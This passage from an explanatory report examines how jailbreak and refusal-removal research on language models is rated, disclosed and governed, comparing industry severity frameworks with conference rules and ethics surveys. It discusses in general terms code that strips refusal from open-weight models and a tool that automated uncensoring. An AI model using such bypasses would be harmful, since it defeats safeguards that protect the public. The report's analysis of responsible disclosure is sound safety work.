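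Hughes would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and Hughes discloses that he is a founding member of that project. The project also includes people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

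He also warns that jailbreak levels share a weakness with CVSS scores, which don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines largely by these scores, but the government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with one that takes more account of circumstances. The same jailbreak technique is far more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's systems than against a customer service chatbot, and none of the four axes measures that difference.

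Other reactions to the proposal were mixed. Security researcher Chema Alonso welcomed it in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (El lado del mal, 2026), because many papers test jailbreaks only against standard sets of prompts, which shows little about their real impact. Techzine agreed that the axes were worth measuring but worried that Anthropic was writing rules for its competitors, and noted that OpenAI was missing from the list of partners.

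### A successor from the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI's absence has mattered less since November 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* describes the framework as intended to provide a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so it has the same narrow subject as Anthropic's draft.

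Tom's Hardware calls the two schemes "strikingly similar" in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, but could not confirm whether Anthropic helped write the new one. The Forum scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, each from 0 to 3. It groups these scores into severity and likelihood, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. Its baseline also moves as public tools improve. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline scores zero for capability gain if it offers no more than the services already sold on the black market.

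The Forum defines some scores more concretely. A jailbreak gets 3 for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, and 3 for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. The capability gain score measures how much of the model's full power a bypass has released, which is the question behind the Fable 5 dispute.

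Capability gain also influences the result more than the other scores do. Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for them. If the ceiling works as that suggests, a technique that adds little capability could not receive a high rating, however easy publication made it to find. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero is not necessarily harmless, and that developers should handle such cases through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

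The Forum is taking comments on the new ratings framework until 21 December and advises against using it in the meantime. Authors can still use the four questions without assigning a level, by stating separately what a technique adds, how widely it works, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. They could also name the public tools used for comparison and the date of the test, so that readers can redo the comparison when better tools appear.

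## What do conferences and institutions require, and do authors comply?

A severity rating can inform authors but doesn't oblige them to act. Conferences have more leverage because researchers need to publish at them to advance their careers. Conference rules differ in what authors must disclose and when, and most fit software flaws or released datasets better than findings about a model's internals.

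### Security conferences

For its 2027 edition, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading academic security conferences, strongly recommends that authors tell the vendors of affected systems about a vulnerability before submitting the paper. Authors who have not done so must explain why, describe their plan, and disclose the vulnerability by the rebuttal deadline, the last date for answering reviewers' questions. The chairs allow more time only in exceptional cases.

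The conference doesn't accept papers on condition that authors make changes later, so reviewers can treat missing disclosure as a reason to reject. If a paper is rejected, its authors can't resubmit it until a year after they first submitted it.

The rule covers any kind of vulnerability in deployed systems, including weaknesses in the refusal mechanism of a model that companies offer as a service. The organisers reason that telling vendors will nearly always help protect users, but this is doubtful when people have already downloaded the weights. Authors have to tell the vendor but don't have to wait for a fix, so a team can comply by emailing the developer on the day of the rebuttal deadline.

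USENIX, which runs another of the four, has relaxed its ethics requirement. For 2026, it required every submission to include a stakeholder-based ethics analysis, which examines who might benefit from the research or be harmed by it (*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, 2025). In the 2027 call for papers, an ethics appendix is strongly encouraged but optional. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject one on those grounds. The call sets no deadline for disclosing vulnerabilities.

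USENIX requires authors to include an "Open Science" appendix that explains how to get their code, data and other materials, or why they can't provide them. It expects authors to make these materials public once it accepts the paper, but recognises "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold them. Even then, it asks authors to show the materials to reviewers in confidence if they can.

This arrangement makes sense for a refusal study because a team could let reviewers check the code that removes refusal without giving it to everyone else. But the team has to justify withholding its code, whereas it can release everything without an ethics appendix and wait to see whether a reviewer objects.

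USENIX also lets authors delay publication. Final papers from its first 2027 review cycle are due on 14 January and normally go online after that date. Authors can ask USENIX to wait until the symposium opens on 11 August, which gives a developer almost seven more months. The delay applies only to the conference's copy, so it achieves little if the authors have already posted the paper elsewhere.

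### The NeurIPS rules

NeurIPS (2026) states in its Code of Ethics that authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the "responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This works only if the owner has a reasonable procedure. If a developer's procedure excludes jailbreaks, authors have nothing to follow, and if it demands open-ended confidentiality, following the rule strictly could prevent them from ever publishing.

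NeurIPS also requires authors to complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and harm. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes the checklist with its answers. Under "Safeguards", authors must state whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release of data or models" with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators or scraped datasets. The guidelines suggest controls such as usage restrictions and safety filters.

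This question, read in its ordinary sense, doesn't cover a description of a mechanism, because a description is neither data nor a model. The table applies the question's wording to what a refusal team might release, and the classification is this report's own.

| What the team releases | Does the safeguards question cover it? |
|---|---|
| Altered weights that no longer refuse | Yes, as a model |
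| A collection of attack prompts or harmful answers | Yes, as data |
| An extracted refusal direction | Unclear, since it is a small data file but not a dataset in the usual sense |
| Code that removes refusal | Probably not |
| A written account of the mechanism | No |

Zeng and colleagues answered that the question didn't apply because they used existing resources and released only research code. That answer is reasonable for their method, which finds interpretable features inside a model. But a team releasing a script that strips refusal from any open-weight model could truthfully give the same answer. The question would close this gap if it also covered code or instructions that let a reader remove a safeguard from an existing model.

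The checklist's question on broader impacts partly fills the gap. Authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use, and the guidelines list gated release and "providing defenses in addition to attacks" as possible responses. Research on a refusal mechanism clearly falls under this question. But authors judge this themselves, and NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

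Reviewers who suspect a breach of the code can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who comment on it but can't reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases. The conference may also investigate after publication, withdraw a paper's published status and inform the authors' institutions.

| | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2027 | USENIX Security, 2027 | NeurIPS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
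| Telling the vendor | Required by the rebuttal deadline | No deadline in the call | Authors should follow the owner's procedure |
| Ethics | Compulsory form, where "None" can be an answer | Appendix encouraged | Compulsory checklist |
| Code and data | Strongly encouraged | Public on acceptance unless authors justify an exception | Encouraged |
| Posting a preprint during review | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

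### A proposal to let reviewers see sensitive evidence

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to check. A developer may report that its model refuses 99 percent of jailbreak attempts, for example, while withholding the attempts and the scoring rules. They propose that authors list each safety claim in a paper and assign it to one of three tiers:

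- Public: authors release enough for others to repeat the evaluation, and can make the claim at full strength.
- Controlled: release would create a material risk, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the evidence. The paper contains a summary and the reasons for each redaction, and the claim is strong but qualified.
- Restricted: authors can't show the evidence even in confidence. They may mention the claim as context, but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

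Authors might choose a restrictive tier just to avoid scrutiny, so reviewers would check the choice and the panel could overrule it.

The valuable idea is that authors can claim less when they withhold details. But a team that withheld its settings for a refusal experiment could still publish a causal conclusion if it showed them to the panel.

However, the proposal would not cover most refusal papers. It applies to very large models and to tests of especially dangerous capabilities, and only when authors argue that a model is safe enough, that it crosses a danger threshold or that a safeguard is adequate. A paper reporting that refusal in an 8-billion-parameter model depends on one direction makes no such argument. The proposal would do more to expose weak evidence for defences than to regulate the publication of attacks.

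### Review inside institutions

Conferences see a paper only after the research is done. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, made six recommendations in 2021 to address this. It asked researchers to report more about the possible consequences of their work and to discuss them routinely. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier and to commend people who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for assessing risky papers. The recommendations are voluntary, but early review would take place while a team can still change the experiment.

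Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, explain why university review boards often don't help with vulnerability research. The boards exist mainly to protect people who take part in studies. They may decline to review this research because it has no human participants, or accept it without the expertise to judge it.

In one well-known case, researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to Linux developers, without their consent, to see whether they would accept it. The researchers consulted their institutional review board only after conference reviewers told them to, and the board decided that the work didn't involve human subjects. A board that doesn't count an experiment on programmers as human-subjects research is unlikely to examine an experiment on a language model's activations.

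Companies may offer researchers even less ethics support. One researcher with industry experience told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that firms don't usually have an ethics department to contact, and that a project had obtained board approval only through its university partners. This is one person's account, and a large AI developer may well have internal checks that outsiders don't see. Many of the researchers interviewed wanted a body serving the whole field that could advise teams while they were still designing a study, but nobody had worked out who would staff or fund it.

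### What 1,154 security papers report

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers published in 2024 at the four leading security conferences and interviewed 24 researchers. They found that 257 papers (22 percent) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities and that 839 (73 percent) contained no discussion of ethics.

Neither figure is a compliance rate. Most of the 839 papers presented theory, system designs or detection methods and didn't report specific vulnerabilities, so their authors often had nothing to disclose. Calculating compliance would require the number of papers that found a fixable flaw, which the researchers don't give. The 257 papers would represent 86 percent if there were 300 such papers and 43 percent if there were 600.

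Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 (88 percent) discussed ethics, compared with about 21 percent of the other 1,038 papers. Researchers who work with people have review boards, established procedures and reviewers who expect an explanation. The difference suggests that clear expectations change what authors write, although studies of people also raise more obvious ethical questions.

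The sample covers one year and only accepted papers, so it leaves out work that reviewers rejected or authors abandoned. None of the four conferences required an ethics discussion in 2024. Three researchers coded the first 460 papers together or compared their results. After that, one person coded each paper and the team discussed unclear cases. The lead author checked a random tenth.

A paper's text is also imperfect evidence of what its authors did. Some teams may have told a vendor without saying so in the paper, and a sentence claiming disclosure doesn't show that the vendor received a usable report. One interviewee who reviews papers said that reviewers can judge only whether authors address ethics in writing, not whether they acted ethically.

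### What 80 language-model security papers report

Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, studied a field closer to jailbreak research. They collected 80 peer-reviewed papers, published between 2019 and 2024, on attacking or defending language technology. Forty-one of the papers didn't discuss ethics, and none reported coordinated disclosure.

Part of the explanation is that many authors attacked older models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, or small models they had trained themselves. There may have been nobody to warn about the small ones. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, also didn't say whether their authors had warned the company. Lent and colleagues add that language researchers like to test many models at once, while proper disclosure means contacting each developer personally.

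The researchers also found that 36 percent of the papers were "functionally closed-source", meaning that they had no code, a broken link or a repository containing only a description. The figure therefore does not separate deliberate withholding from neglect, such as forgetting to upload a file.

These findings apply only loosely to research on refusal. The team searched for terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", but not "jailbreak". They excluded preprints because they wanted claims that reviewers had checked, though they acknowledge that many attack papers appear only as preprints and suspect that practice is worse in those. The sample covers its chosen area fairly well, with 70 of the roughly 200 relevant papers at the main language technology conferences.

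### Is missing code a failure or a precaution?

Lent and colleagues count missing code as a failure because of how they expect attackers and defenders to behave. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers have a strong motive to rebuild a published method, so they will find the time.
2. Defenders are busy with other work and may not manage to rebuild it.
3. Withholding code therefore delays defenders more than attackers.

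They cite a security company's finding that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. They also note that security specialists have largely rejected secrecy as a protection because it is hard to maintain and gives a false sense of safety.

Researchers who withhold material as a precaution, like some of those behind the release decisions described earlier, are thinking of less skilled attackers. A criminal group with programmers may well rebuild a method in days, but a curious person with a laptop probably won't. The number of people making uncensored models surged once a free tool appeared, which supports this view. The premise that attackers will always find the time holds for skilled attackers, but the people the tool added were less skilled.

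The argument also assumes that defenders can use the code to protect someone. They can if they run the model as a service, but if people have downloaded the weights, the code helps only with the next release.

The case for releasing code is much stronger when the code is used to test a defence, as the JBShield detector showed. The 36 percent figure doesn't distinguish between omitting such code and deciding to withhold a working bypass.

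Lent and colleagues are more flexible in their advice to authors than in their count. They recommend releasing code "when appropriate" and otherwise explaining in the paper why not, which is close to the current rule at USENIX. They also ask authors to consider whether a finding too dangerous to publish with code should be public at all. A future survey could count unexplained omissions as failures and record explained ones separately.

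They recommend contacting affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. For open-weight models from small organisations, they suggest emailing the authors or opening an issue on the site that hosts the model. Anyone can read an issue on a public project page, so a team should use it only to ask for a private contact, without describing the finding.

### Who can enforce a rule after a preprint?

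All of these conferences let authors post a preprint, a version of the paper that appears before or during peer review. A team could put its full method online the day it submits, inform the developer months later, just before the rebuttal deadline, and still meet the IEEE symposium's deadline. Reviewers could object that the team had caused gratuitous harm, but the method would already be public.

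The conferences limit publicity during review so that reviewers don't learn whose paper they are reading. NeurIPS treats aggressive advertising as a possible violation. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks authors not to advertise their results widely, but permits them to give talks. A preprint containing a working bypass would satisfy these limits if it weren't widely advertised.

A conference can do little once a runnable demonstration is public, as it was when NeurIPS accepted the 2024 refusal study. If the reviewers had objected, they could have rejected the paper, but nobody could have recalled the demonstration.

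The researchers interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues disagreed about what reviewers should do in such cases. Some favoured rejection, partly to avoid setting a precedent. Others thought that banning a finished paper came too late and would only lead its authors to publish elsewhere. The IEEE symposium takes a middle course by publishing a short statement with each accepted paper that lists the reviewers' reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. These statements could warn later authors that reviewers disapproved of a release, but they do not protect anyone from the method.

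The threat of rejection can still influence researchers before they post a paper, if they want a conference to accept it. Employers and funders can act earlier. A university or company can require a colleague outside the project to read a sensitive paper before it goes online. Lent and colleagues cite a proposal for funders to require ethical assessments when researchers apply for money and again while the work is under way. A funder could also require the team to agree a release plan before posting anything, and withhold later payments if the team ignored it.

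People outside these institutions can ignore all such conditions. The programmer who automated the removal of refusal in late 2025 didn't need a conference to accept the tool. The main control left on such a release is the site that hosts the files, which can usually act only after people have had a chance to copy them.
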